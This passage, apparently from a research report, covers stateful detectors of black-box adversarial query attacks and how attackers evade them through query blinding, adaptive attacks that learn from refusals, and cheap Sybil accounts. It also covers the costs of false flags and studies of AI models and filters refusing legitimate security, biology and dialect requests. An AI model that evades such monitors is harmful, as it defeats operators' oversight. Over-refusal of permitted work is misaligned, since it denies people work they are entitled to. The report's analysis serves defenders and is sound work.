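The detector flags a query if D(q) falls below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set if the whole set arrived in random order. This is a fiftieth of the rate that Xu and colleagues allowed for feature squeezing, though Chen and colleagues say that a real service may need an even lower rate. The 0.1 per cent rate applies to customers who send unrelated pictures. Our photographer, who crops and brightens one beach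 picture several times, would not be flagged either, because it takes dozens of similar uploads to bring the average down far enough.

The number 50 is a compromise. Averaging over more neighbours allowed a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, but the gain levelled off at around 50, and the detector can't flag an account until it has sent that many queries.

The researchers tested two existing attacks on CIFAR-10 and let each continue after being flagged, as if from a new account. Both eventually succeeded every time. The first, which estimates directions, took 325,200 queries on average and raised 6,377 flags. The second, which follows the boundary, took 14,720 queries and raised 288. Each attack raised one flag for every 51 queries, the shortest interval possible, because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears the account's history after each flag.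 The number of flags therefore mostly reflects the length of the attack.

An attacker who knows about the detector can alter each query enough to make it look new but not enough to change the classifier's answer. Chen and colleagues call this query blinding. Simple alterations hardly helped. With changes in brightness, the direction-estimating attack succeeded 55 per cent of the time and still raised a flag every 51 queries. With a neural network trained to make the alterations, it succeeded 76 per cent of the time, in 13,400 queries on average, and raised 97 flags, or one every 138 queries. The same attack raised only 12 flags against a version of the detector that compared pixels directly, so the encoder contributes a good deal to detection.

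The researchers also estimated the cost of an attack that avoids flags altogether. They imagined an attacker with a single account who knows when the next query would raise a flag and first sends enough harmless queries to prevent it. If the service keeps the last 10,000 queries, their most effective attack would need about 970,000 queries to produce one adversarial example. At Google's prices for image classification at the time, this would cost about $1,500, compared with about $20 without the defence.

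### A record shared across accounts

Making attackers lose accounts works only if accounts are expensive. Li and colleagues assume that one attacker can control many of them, known as Sybil accounts, and continue from one where another left off. Their detector, Blacklight, therefore compares each query with everybody's recent queries, and the service refuses the ones it flags without banning anyone. This requires a much faster comparison. Blacklight makes a short fingerprint of each picture in three steps:

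1. It rounds the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, to steps of 50, so that very small changes usually disappear.
2. It writes the picture out as one long row of values and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, or 50 for large pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 such windows. A one-way hash function turns each window into a number that looks random and that nobody can feasibly turn back into pixels. The calculation includes a secret value, so outsiders can't reproduce it.
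3. It sorts these hashes by size and keeps the top 50.

Identical windows always produce identical hashes, so near-copies of a picture keep mostly the same 50 hashes. If an attacker changes one colour value by enough to survive the rounding, at most 20 of the 3,053 windows contain that value, so on average fewer than one of the 50 retained hashes changes. Blacklight flags a query that shares more than 25 hashes with any single earlier fingerprint. Li and colleagues proved that the chance of two pictures sharing that many hashes is at most the chance of drawing more than 25 shared windows in a random sample of 50. For two pictures with a quarter of their windows in common, it is below one in a thousand.

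Blacklight was tested against five attacks on four classifiers, which covered handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It detected every attack before it succeeded, with a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent. For four of the five attacks, Blacklight first flagged a query after two to seven queries on average, and it flagged at least 95 per cent of the attack's queries overall. It was slower against the boundary-following attack that Chen and colleagues had also used, taking 19 to 48 queries to raise the first flag and flagging 62 to 95 per cent of the queries. When the service refused every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Some would have failed even without Blacklight, since in seven of the 20 combinations of attack and classifier, fewer than half of the attacks finished within that limit.

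In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, the 2019 detector flagged fewer than 2 per cent of attack queries, and attackers who carried on succeeded between 78 and 100 per cent of the time. The share is low because the detector clears its record after every flag, so it can flag at most one query in 51. Chen and colleagues relied on the ban to stop the attacker, so the comparison mainly measures what happens when bans have no effect.

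A shared store can't grow forever, so the operator would clear it, perhaps once a day. A patient attacker could stop at each refusal and resume after the next clearing. Li and colleagues calculated that the fastest of their attacks would take 1,092 days to succeed this way.

### What attackers learn from refusals

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues reversed these results in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). They attacked four defences: the two described above; PIHA, which also has a shared store but uses a different kind of image fingerprint; and IIoT-SDA, which protects a malware classifier. Their attackers knew nothing in advance about the defence, not even whether there was one.

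The attacks work because attackers can learn about the detector from the service's responses. A refusal shows that the detector classed the query as too similar to an earlier one, and an ordinary answer suggests that it did not. With enough responses, an attacker can estimate how different the next query must be to avoid refusal. Earlier attackers disguised their queries without this information, so they risked changing a query too little to avoid refusal or so much that the answer no longer helped them.

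Feng and colleagues adapted six attacks in this way and tried each on 100 inputs. The table gives the success rate of the best attack in each case, before and after adaptation. CelebA-HQ is a collection of celebrity portraits.

| Defence and data | Best ordinary attack | Best adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 99% |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | 0% | 100% |
| Blacklight, CelebA-HQ | 0% | 100% |
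| PIHA, CIFAR-10 | 29% | 99% |
| PIHA, ImageNet | 28% | 100% |
| PIHA, CelebA-HQ | 39% | 100% |
| IIoT-SDA, malware | 91% | 100% |

Adapting the attacks raised their success rate from zero to nearly 100% only against Blacklight, the strongest of the four defences. Ordinary attacks already had some success against PIHA and a great deal against the malware defence. Some adapted attacks did much worse than the best. Against Blacklight on ImageNet, three of the six succeeded half the time or less, though an attacker can choose the one that works.

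The adapted attacks were also cheap. One needed about 900 queries against an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier and about 1,500 against Blacklight. At typical prices of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, the defences added from under $1 to about $18 to the cost of an adversarial example.

Attackers didn't need to adapt their attacks to beat the 2019 detector, because attack programs had become much more efficient. Ordinary attacks spread over 2 to 21 accounts succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time. Attackers still lost roughly one account for every 50 queries, but an attack that took only 67 queries needed two accounts. Part of the gain in efficiency came from easier conditions, since some of these attacks used confidence scores or counted any wrong class as a success. An attack that used only labels and aimed for a chosen class, as in the 2019 tests, took 1,063 queries and 21 accounts.

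Feng and colleagues then tried some simple repairs. They set Blacklight to flag less similar pictures as well. This raised its false positive rate on about a million small photographs from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent, and every attack still succeeded more than 63 per cent of the time. They also replaced its fingerprints with two other well-known kinds, one of them developed by Facebook. An adapted attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time against one kind and 96 per cent against the other. When they ran Blacklight and PIHA together, attacks still succeeded between 63 and 95 per cent of the time.

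### The trade-off between detection and false positives

Members of the same group studied mathematically why a stricter setting has such large drawbacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) begins with a simplified model, which is easiest to follow on a line. Each honest picture is a number close to a different whole number. The detector rounds every query to the nearest whole number and flags it if an earlier query rounded to the same one. The attacker takes a picture and adds random noise with standard deviation β.

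Let α_det be the share of attack queries that the detector flags. Let α_fp be the false positive rate, which in this model is the chance that an honest picture strays outside its own interval. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Then

α_det ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β)) · (1 − α_fp)

The expression 2 − 2Φ(0.5/β) is the probability that the noise exceeds 0.5, which is enough to move a picture from the middle of its interval into the next one. With a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the detector can flag at most 95 per cent of attack queries if β is 0.25, 68 per cent if β is 0.5, and 38 per cent if β is 1. Raising the false positive rate to 10 per cent increases the limit for β = 0.5 only from 68 to 71 per cent. In this model, the spread of the attacker's queries affects detection far more than the false positive rate the operator will tolerate.

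The general theorem covers any method H of turning pictures into features, provided that H roughly preserves distances: a change of length r in the picture changes the features by at least K_L·r and at most K_U·r. The detector flags a query whose features lie within τ of an earlier query's. The proof first shows that a low false positive rate limits τ. If M is the average distance between two honest pictures, Markov's inequality (which uses an average to limit how often large values can occur) gives

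τ ≤ K_U · M / (1 − α_fp)

The detector can flag an attack query only if the noise δ is no longer than τ/K_L. Combining the two conditions gives

α_det ≤ Pr[ ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) · M / (1 − α_fp) ]

This ceiling falls as attackers spread their queries and rises as the operator accepts more false positives. But it is loose, dropping noticeably below 100 per cent only when the noise is at least about as long as the average distance between unrelated pictures. In the theorem, a false positive is also a chance match between just two honest pictures. A detector with a shared store compares each new picture with perhaps a million others, so its false positive rate per query can be far higher than its rate per pair.

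The measurements that accompany the theorem are therefore more informative about real detectors. Hooda and colleagues tested the fingerprints of Blacklight and PIHA, mostly on a million images from each of two collections. Every gain in detection brought more false positives, and wider noise made this trade-off worse. On ImageNet, both methods performed badly unless the noise was small.

Wider noise also gives attackers a poorer estimate of which change to make. In the experiments, steps based on widely spread queries increased the classifier's error less. A defence could in principle work by forcing attackers to spread their queries so far apart that the answers become useless. The attacks by Feng and colleagues suggest that existing detectors don't force attackers to spread their queries nearly that far.

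### Honest users who send similar pictures

Similar queries are only indirect evidence of an attack. A customer who sends a classifier hundreds of almost identical stills from a security camera will look much like somebody searching for an adversarial example. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026), Lee, Fang and Chang try both to solve this problem and to resist adapted attacks.

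Their detector has two stages. The first looks for similar pictures, as Blacklight does, but it counts more pictures as similar and rounds pixel values with secret randomness, which makes its behaviour harder to infer. It groups the matches into sequences. Once a sequence contains 15 queries, the second stage examines the classifier's confidence scores for them (also called soft labels) in order of arrival. Attackers choose each query based on earlier answers, so their scores tend to depend on the preceding ones. The scores for honest users' stills should vary independently. The detector checks for dependence with the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, and flags the sequence if the result would be unlikely by chance. An operator can use this method even if customers see only labels, because the classifier calculates the scores anyway.

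In one experiment, the researchers prepared 100 attack sequences and 300 harmless ones for each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each sequence was 50 queries long. The harmless sequences were unrelated photographs, noisy copies of one photograph, or successive camera stills. The two-stage detector flagged every attack and no harmless sequence. Blacklight with its standard settings also flagged every attack, but it wrongly flagged at least 96 of every 100 camera sequences. When the researchers retuned it to avoid such mistakes, it caught only about half of the attacks.

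Another experiment hid attacks in a stream of ordinary photographs and camera stills. The detector found nearly all the attack queries. Its false positive rate was zero on CIFAR-10 but averaged 6 per cent on ImageNet and reached 9 per cent for one attack, although the paper's abstract gives 6 per cent as the maximum. The paper defines the rate inconsistently, once as the share of honest queries flagged and once as the share of flags that fall on honest queries. On the first definition, a site with a million honest uploads a day would flag 60,000 of them. However, two in seven of the honest pictures in the test were camera stills, a higher share than most websites would receive.

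Neither adapted attack that Lee and colleagues tried got past the new detector within 50,000 queries, but the test was narrow. It used 20 pictures from each collection and only two of the six attacks that Feng and colleagues had adapted. On ImageNet, those two had been among the weakest against Blacklight. The test also covered only the first stage, so it didn't include attackers who try to disguise the pattern in their scores.

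### Programs and text

Similarity is harder to define for programs than for pictures. An attacker who alters a picture usually wants it to look the same to a person, so successive versions stay close together. The author of a malicious program only has to keep it working, so two versions can differ a great deal. Honest software developers, on the other hand, may submit successive releases that share most of their code.

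The malware defence that Feng and colleagues attacked arranges a program's code in a grid, encodes the grid with a neural network, and compares the result with the 11 most similar earlier submissions from the same account. The attacker could make larger changes than in the image tests, and one ordinary attack succeeded 91 per cent of the time after an average of 210 queries. However, the attacks changed numbers in the grid, and a change that fools the classifier may also break the program. The success rates don't measure how many of the altered programs would still run.

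For text, a detector can make fingerprints from numerical representations of the words. Feng and colleagues confirmed that Blacklight could stop an existing attack that replaces words with synonyms until a classifier of film reviews gives the wrong answer. On 100 samples, the attack's success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero. A preliminary version adapted to evade Blacklight succeeded 78 per cent of the time, but it changed a fifth of the words on average, which a reader might well notice.

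Operators of language models could use query records to look for people searching for a jailbreak. The search can be long, as the tests of Anthropic's classifiers showed. But a jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to an original prompt, so two attempts may ask for the same thing in quite different words. Thousands of honest users may also ask nearly the same question. A useful detector would have to compare what the prompts ask for and how they try to get it, which is a different problem from matching pixels.

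### Attacks that leave little in the record

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no query history can reveal an attack prepared on a substitute model, and they suggest combining their detector with a classifier trained on adversarial examples made for other models. On CIFAR-10, this training cut the success rate of one transferred attack from 74 to 14 per cent. It also raised the error rate on ordinary pictures from 8 to 15 per cent, so honest users get more wrong results even when nobody is attacking.

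An attacker who doesn't care which picture gets through also leaves no cluster of similar queries. Chen and colleagues note that their classifier was right 92 per cent of the time, so it would misclassify about one ordinary picture in 13. An attacker with a large collection could send unrelated pictures until one passed. The fixed edits that Alecci and colleagues tried on commercial filters needed only one altered version of each picture, so a detector that looks for dozens of near-copies would have missed them.

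Keeping a record also affects the privacy of honest users, because a service that could otherwise delete a picture after classifying it must store something derived from it. Chen and colleagues chose encodings partly because 256 numbers reveal less than a full copy of the picture and take up less space. They estimated that a customer who sent queries at Google's maximum rate for 100 hours would generate 5.5 gigabytes of encodings, which would cost the provider about 14 cents a month to store. Blacklight stores only one-way hashes, which the operator discards at each clearing. Clearing the record more often protects users better but lets a patient attacker resume sooner.

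A shared store creates another problem, because the detector compares each user's pictures with those of other users. Test collections contain mostly distinct photographs, whereas people on a real website repost the same popular pictures. Blacklight's rule would reject a picture if someone else had uploaded it since the store was last cleared.

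## How often a flag is wrong

Researchers tuned several of the detectors described above to flag about 0.1 per cent of honest queries, but an operator deciding what to do about a flag needs to know what share of flags fall on attackers. Suppose our website receives a million honest queries and 100 attack queries in a day, and its detector catches 90 of the attacks. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it also flags 1,000 honest queries. Only 90 of the 1,090 flags, about 8 per cent, are right.

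Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let p be the share of all queries that come from attackers, known as the base rate. As before, α_det is the share of attack queries that the detector flags and α_fp is the false positive rate. Then

P(attack | flag) = p·α_det / (p·α_det + (1 − p)·α_fp)

In the example p is about one in 10,000, so most flagged queries are honest. Catching all 100 attack queries would raise the share of correct flags only from 8 to 9 per cent, but cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current value would raise it to 47 per cent. A missing flag is much more reliable, since only 10 of the 999,010 unflagged queries are attacks.

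People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge such results, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied this argument to programs that search computer logs for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. If the detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm for one in 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms would be right. If it raised a false alarm for one in 1,000, about 2 per cent of its alarms would be right. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system far more than the detection rate does.

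Axelsson had to assume these numbers because figures on real intrusions were scarce. He also found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, so he relied on studies of power stations, mills and ships. These suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. A system that bans accounts automatically has no operator to doubt the flags, so it would act on all 1,090.

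The base rate also changes from day to day. If one attacker sends 1,500 queries and the detector catches 90 per cent of them, 1,350 of that day's 2,350 flags are correct, or 57 per cent. But those 1,350 flags all concern one person, while the 1,000 false flags may concern hundreds of people. An operator who is considering bans therefore has to count accounts rather than flags.

### Counting flags by account

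Suppose 1,000 honest users each send 1,000 queries in a day, and every query has the same independent chance α_fp of a false flag. A user who sends n queries receives at least one false flag with probability 1 − (1 − α_fp)ⁿ. For 1,000 queries and a false-flag rate of 0.1 per cent, this is 63 per cent, so a website that closed accounts after one flag would close about 630 honest accounts that day. The chance of five or more flags is about 0.4 per cent, so a website that waited for five flags would close about four accounts. The chance of ten or more is about one in nine million.

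A higher limit gives an attacker with one account only a few more queries. At a detection rate of 90 per cent, the attacker reaches ten flags after about 11 queries. But the attacker can spread the 90 flags over Sybil accounts. Staying below a limit of five flags per account takes 23 accounts, while staying below a limit of ten takes only 10 accounts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) analyses rules for how long to wait before responding to a signal. Because hackers are rare, acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless.

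Some operators count flags this way. OpenAI tells developers that it may temporarily withdraw access to certain models if suspicious cybersecurity activity in their traffic exceeds set thresholds. If an organisation doesn't give each of its users a separate identifier, the whole organisation can lose access. A company that forwarded all million queries in our example through one account would collect 1,000 false flags a day, so any fixed limit on the number of flags would penalise it for its size. A limit on the share of queries flagged would treat large and small customers more equally.

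### Honest users who are flagged again and again

The figure of 0.4 per cent depends on false flags being independent. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 honest users do work that resembles an attack. The detector flags 5 per cent of their queries and 0.05 per cent of everyone else's, so the overall false positive rate is still about 0.1 per cent. Each of the ten collects about 50 flags, and a limit of ten flags closes all ten of their accounts. If the website also has one attacker who exceeds the limit, only one of the 11 closed accounts belongs to an attacker.

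Detectors that look for similar queries can mistake stills from a single camera for an attack. Blacklight wrongly flagged nearly every camera sequence in tests by Lee and colleagues, but none of the sequences of unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs. A customer who sends camera stills would therefore be wrongly flagged every day, while most other customers would never be flagged.

Language models can mistake honest work for an attack when the two share vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused or evaded 12.2 per cent of them. The rate was 43.8 per cent for hardening systems against attack and 34.3 per cent for analysing malware, but zero for analysing logs.

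Campbell and colleagues also tested for clustering directly, by finding the ten prompts closest in meaning to each prompt. The models had refused 32.7 per cent of the neighbours of refused prompts and 12.3 per cent of the neighbours of other prompts. They refused 21.8 per cent of prompts that mentioned permission or the competition and 11.6 per cent of the rest. When the researchers removed these statements from the first group, its refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent, so the students' explanations seem to have made refusal more likely. The totals include vague answers as well as outright refusals, and the three models date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

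Companies acknowledge that false flags persist. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a stronger cybersecurity classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns that automated systems may mistake security professionals' work for misuse and send it to a fallback model, though the company expects this to affect only a very small part of its traffic. Those errors can still affect a large part of one person's work. Sharma and colleagues likewise measured a small average rise in refusals in 2025, but the rise was larger for chemistry questions.

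Biologists face even higher rates of wrong flags. For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), 14 specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hidden biological hazard. The researchers gave both sets to 16 combinations of a 2026 model and the software that runs it. These combinations refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from filters that the companies run separately from the models. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4 per cent.

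Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. If a detector's α_fp is higher than its α_det, then by Bayes' rule a flag lowers the probability of an attack. Wintermute and colleagues suspect that the filters react to words such as "pathogen", while the hazards lay in attached files. They wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, which many of the routine tasks contained, so these tasks test the filters harder than ordinary traffic would. They also say that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", and that a developer might reasonably refuse some of them.

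A filter can wrongly flag a request because of the dialect it is written in. For *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had a language model translate 2,400 harmless requests for pictures from Standard American English into five other dialects. One open-source filter wrongly flagged 15.6 per cent of the originals, 32.4 per cent of the versions in African American English and 43.8 per cent of those in Chicano English. The rate barely changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English. Random typing errors that altered the requests by a similar amount had almost no effect on the filter, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the increases.

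OpenAI's moderation service didn't show this pattern in the same tests. It flagged at most 0.25 per cent of harmless prompts in any dialect, but it caught only 30 per cent of harmful prompts in Standard American English and 25 to 30 per cent in the other dialects. No native speakers checked the translations, so the study measures how filters react to features of a dialect, and filters may flag real speakers more or less often.

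Text moderation has long had this problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that five commercial services still tended to flag dialects, reclaimed insults and replies that oppose abuse too often. Moderators who quote abusive posts to discuss them would probably be flagged for the same reason.

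In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested moderation systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities the slurs target had judged whether each post used the slur as an insult or reclaimed it. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every insult. Its developers built it mainly to screen conversations with language models, not social media posts like these. If a website used it anyway, someone who often reclaimed these slurs would be flagged for every such post.

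Changing the threshold doesn't remove these differences. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that the classifier it tested was more likely to flag harmless African American English at any given threshold. Retraining may work better. When Kim and colleagues trained a filter only on Standard American English, its false positive rate in the other dialects differed from its rate in Standard American English by 11.5 percentage points on average. Training on equal amounts of all six dialects removed the gap, although the test prompts were produced by the same automatic translation as the training prompts.

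### Choosing a threshold by the harm of each error

To settle the trade-off that Hooda and colleagues described, between false positives and missed attacks, the operator has to put a cost on each error. Let C_fp be the harm of acting against one honest query and C_fn the harm of missing one attack query. With N_h honest queries and N_a attack queries a day, the expected daily cost at threshold t is

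cost(t) = N_h·α_fp(t)·C_fp + N_a·(1 − α_det(t))·C_fn

The best threshold is the one with the lowest total harm. In our example, N_h is a million and N_a is 100. We assign a harm of 1 unit to a wrongly refused query, 500 to a wrongly closed account and 50 to a missed attack query. The operator can choose a sensitive setting, with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent and a detection rate of 90 per cent, or a strict one, with rates of 0.01 per cent and 60 per cent. For simplicity, we assume each false flag falls on a different account.

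| Setting | Honest queries flagged | Attack queries missed | Daily cost if flags lead to refusal | Daily cost if flags close accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Strict | 100 | 40 | 2,100 | 52,000 |
| Sensitive | 1,000 | 10 | 1,500 | 500,500 |

The sensitive setting is best for refusing queries. For closing accounts, the strict setting is better than the sensitive one, but having no detector is best. The costs are invented, and the table doesn't count one benefit of closing an account, that it also blocks the attacker's later queries from that account. But this benefit would have to be very large to justify closing an account after a single flag.

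The operator can apply the same reasoning to one case at a time. If q is the probability that a flagged query is an attack, acting has an expected cost of (1 − q)·C_fp and doing nothing has an expected cost of q·C_fn. Acting is therefore better when

q > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

With the costs above, refusing a query is worthwhile when q exceeds about 2 per cent, and closing the account when q exceeds 91 per cent. A single flag that is right 8 per cent of the time is therefore enough to justify refusal, but far from enough to justify closing the account. Ten flags on one account would be enough to close it if errors were independent. But the ten users whose work resembles an attack would also collect that many flags, so only one in 11 such accounts would be hostile. The operator would need other evidence before closing one, such as a review by someone who understands the user's work.

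In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it knowingly accepted many false positives among biologists because misuse of Fable 5, a language model it released that year, could be catastrophic. This corresponds to a very large C_fn in the formula. Anthropic also kept C_fp fairly low by sending blocked requests to a less capable model. But the harm to one person can grow faster than the number of blocked requests. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research because the safeguards block a large fraction of queries in fields such as virology and drug design. A virologist's loss is therefore closer to losing access to the model than to having one question refused.

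The cost formula also sets a limit on the false positive rate. Acting on flags does less harm than having no detector only if

α_fp < (N_a / N_h) · α_det · (C_fn / C_fp)

If a detector catches 90 per cent of adversarial queries, the operator can tolerate wrongly flagging up to 0.45 per cent of honest queries when a flag leads to a refusal, but only 0.0009 per cent when it closes an account. On a site with a million honest queries a day, those limits are 4,500 wrongly refused queries and nine wrongly closed accounts a day.

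## Refusing, restricting and banning suspected attackers

Lockouts range from refusing a query to closing an account. In between, an operator can slow an account down, pass its requests to a weaker model, or ask its owner for proof of identity.

| Response | What an attacker loses | What a wrongly suspected user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the query | One answer | One answer |
| Slow the account | Time | Time, especially for people with a lot to send |
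| Serve a weaker model | The stronger model's help with that request | Quality, sometimes for the rest of the conversation |
| Demand proof of identity | Anonymity, and the ability to start again cheaply | Privacy and effort, or all access if the check goes wrong |
| Close the account | The account and the price of a new one | Everything that depends on the account |

The order doesn't suit everyone. A security researcher who needs the strongest model may prefer to show a passport rather than receive weaker answers, while someone with good reasons to stay anonymous would rather accept the weaker answers.

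### Refusing the query

Li and colleagues explain why Blacklight, their detector of near-copies, refuses suspicious queries instead of banning the accounts that send them. A ban makes every false positive more harmful, which could discourage companies from using the detector. It also does little against attackers with many accounts, who can switch to another. A mistaken refusal blocks only one of our photographer's uploads. And because Blacklight compares each query with those from all accounts, it can detect the next near-copy whichever account sends it.

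Refusing queries works only if the detector catches most of an attack's queries. In a simplified model where an attack needs n answers and the detector refuses each query independently with probability α_det, the attacker has to send about n / (1 − α_det) queries. Refusing 99 per cent of them makes the attack 100 times as long and refusing 90 per cent makes it ten times as long, but refusing half only doubles it. Blacklight caught most of the queries in the attacks that its developers tried, but not in the adapted attacks of Feng and colleagues.

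### Slowing the account

After a refusal, the attacker still has the account and can try again at once. A limit on uploads slows a long attack. If our website accepted 100 pictures a day from each account, an attack of 3,591 queries would take 36 days and one of 328 queries would take four. But an attacker with 36 accounts could finish the longer attack in a day. The limit would also delay a photographer with 1,000 wedding pictures, who would need ten days to upload them.

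Social networks avoid much of this harm by counting violations instead of uploads. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, collected the published rules of two networks. Facebook let users put 1,000 photos in one album but stopped an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations". The researchers estimate that a single account could send at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as many harmless pictures as forbidden ones.

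According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a suspension for suspicious traffic lasts seven days unless the developer gets support to lift it sooner.

### What a blocked query costs the attacker

Designers of attacks usually try to send as few queries as possible. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure where a blocked upload harms the attacker more than an allowed one. They call a query "flagged" when the classifier itself puts it in a forbidden class, so the operator needs no separate detector. On our website, every blocked picture would count against the account that sent it. The cost of an attack is then

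cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Here Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ is the base cost of sending one, Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, and c_flagged is the additional cost of each flag.

The researchers measured two attacks that use only the classifier's output labels, HopSkipJump and RayS, on an ImageNet classifier. ImageNet contains mostly harmless photographs, so they treated each picture's own class as the forbidden one. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a small change (at most 8 on a scale of 255 for any colour value). The prices of $0.001 per query and $1 per flag are invented.

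| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Cost if flags are free | Cost at $1 per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 | $3.59 | $1,792.59 |
| RayS | 328 | 244 | $0.33 | $244.33 |

RayS costs less than HopSkipJump either way, although the classifier flags 74 per cent of RayS's queries and only 50 per cent of HopSkipJump's. At these prices, flags account for more than 99 per cent of the cost of both attacks. An attacker therefore has reason to send many more harmless queries to avoid a few flags, but no earlier attack was designed to make that trade.

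Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks to send more harmless queries and fewer flagged ones, cutting the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Their version of RayS sent two to three and a half times as many harmless queries, which saves money if flags are expensive. For attacks that limit the overall size of the change instead of the largest change to any one value, the most effective redesigns needed hundreds of times as many harmless queries. The ordinary HopSkipJump attack of this type used 1,752 queries, 953 of them flagged, and would cost about $955 at our prices. The redesigned version had only about 611 flagged queries but more than a million harmless ones, so it would cost about $1,745. It would save money only if flags were even more expensive or harmless queries were cheaper.

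They also attacked a commercial filter for explicit images. Ordinary RayS needed 172 flagged queries to get a picture through, and the redesigned version needed 79. The changes to the pictures were noticeable but left the content recognisable. If a website restricted each account after seven violations, as Facebook did, the ordinary attack would use up 25 accounts and the redesigned one would use up 12.

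The model does not account for detectors that compare queries with one another or for attackers who prepare a picture on a substitute model. The redesigned attacks are not built to evade such detectors, which might react to the additional harmless queries. Attackers who use a substitute model send no search queries to the target, so no penalty for flagged queries deters the preparation.

### What a replacement account costs

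A ban costs the attacker roughly the price of another account. Attackers prepare for bans by collecting Sybil accounts, which are multiple accounts controlled by one party. An attack with 172 flagged queries spread across 25 accounts then looks like 25 minor offenders to an operator that counts violations by account.

Most platforms try to prevent this by texting a code to a phone number when somebody opens an account. Companies with large banks of SIM cards receive these texts and sell the codes. For *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), University of Cambridge researchers tracked the daily price of these codes for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Average prices for the year to July 2025 were $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the university's *Price of a bot army revealed across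 hundreds of online platforms*. The worldwide average for Meta, Facebook's owner, was also $0.08. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

With these prices, we can better guess what a flag costs. If an account costs $0.08 and lasts until its seventh violation, each flag costs about one cent instead of a dollar. The HopSkipJump attack in the table would then cost about $24 instead of $1,793, and RayS about $3. The 25 accounts for the commercial filter would cost $2. At Japan's average price, a flag would cost about 70 cents and the HopSkipJump attack about $1,264.

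The same prices weaken the case Chen and colleagues made in 2019 for banning accounts, which depended on new accounts being expensive. Their cheapest attack raised 97 flags, and replacing an account after each one would cost about $25 in codes at the US average price. The later attacks that Feng and colleagues spread over 2 to 21 accounts would cost between $0.52 and $5.46.

A verification code does not always produce a working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21 per cent of attempts succeeded with one large provider and over 90 per cent with another. They attribute much of the gap to the type of phone number, since many platforms now block virtual ones. If an attacker paid the average US price for every attempt, including failures, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the worse provider and under 30 cents from the better one. If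 the service also requires a paid subscription, the attacker has to pay for that again with each replacement account.

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Stricter checks don't end the trade, though. *Account Farmers and Sellers*, by the security company DomainTools, describes a Chinese-language seller of TikTok accounts that advertises some as already verified under a real name. Another seller asks between £5 and €300 for Google advertising accounts because such accounts are trusted. For an operator that relies on bans, the price of the cheapest account that still works matters more than the detector's accuracy.

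### Passing the request to a weaker model

Companies that run language models can also send a flagged request to a less capable model, known as a fallback, which answers if its own safeguards allow it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in 2026, it sent suspicious cybersecurity traffic to the older GPT-5.2. At first the checks applied to whole accounts, and users could regain the stronger model by verifying their identity. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases, so that a mistaken flag would affect only one request.

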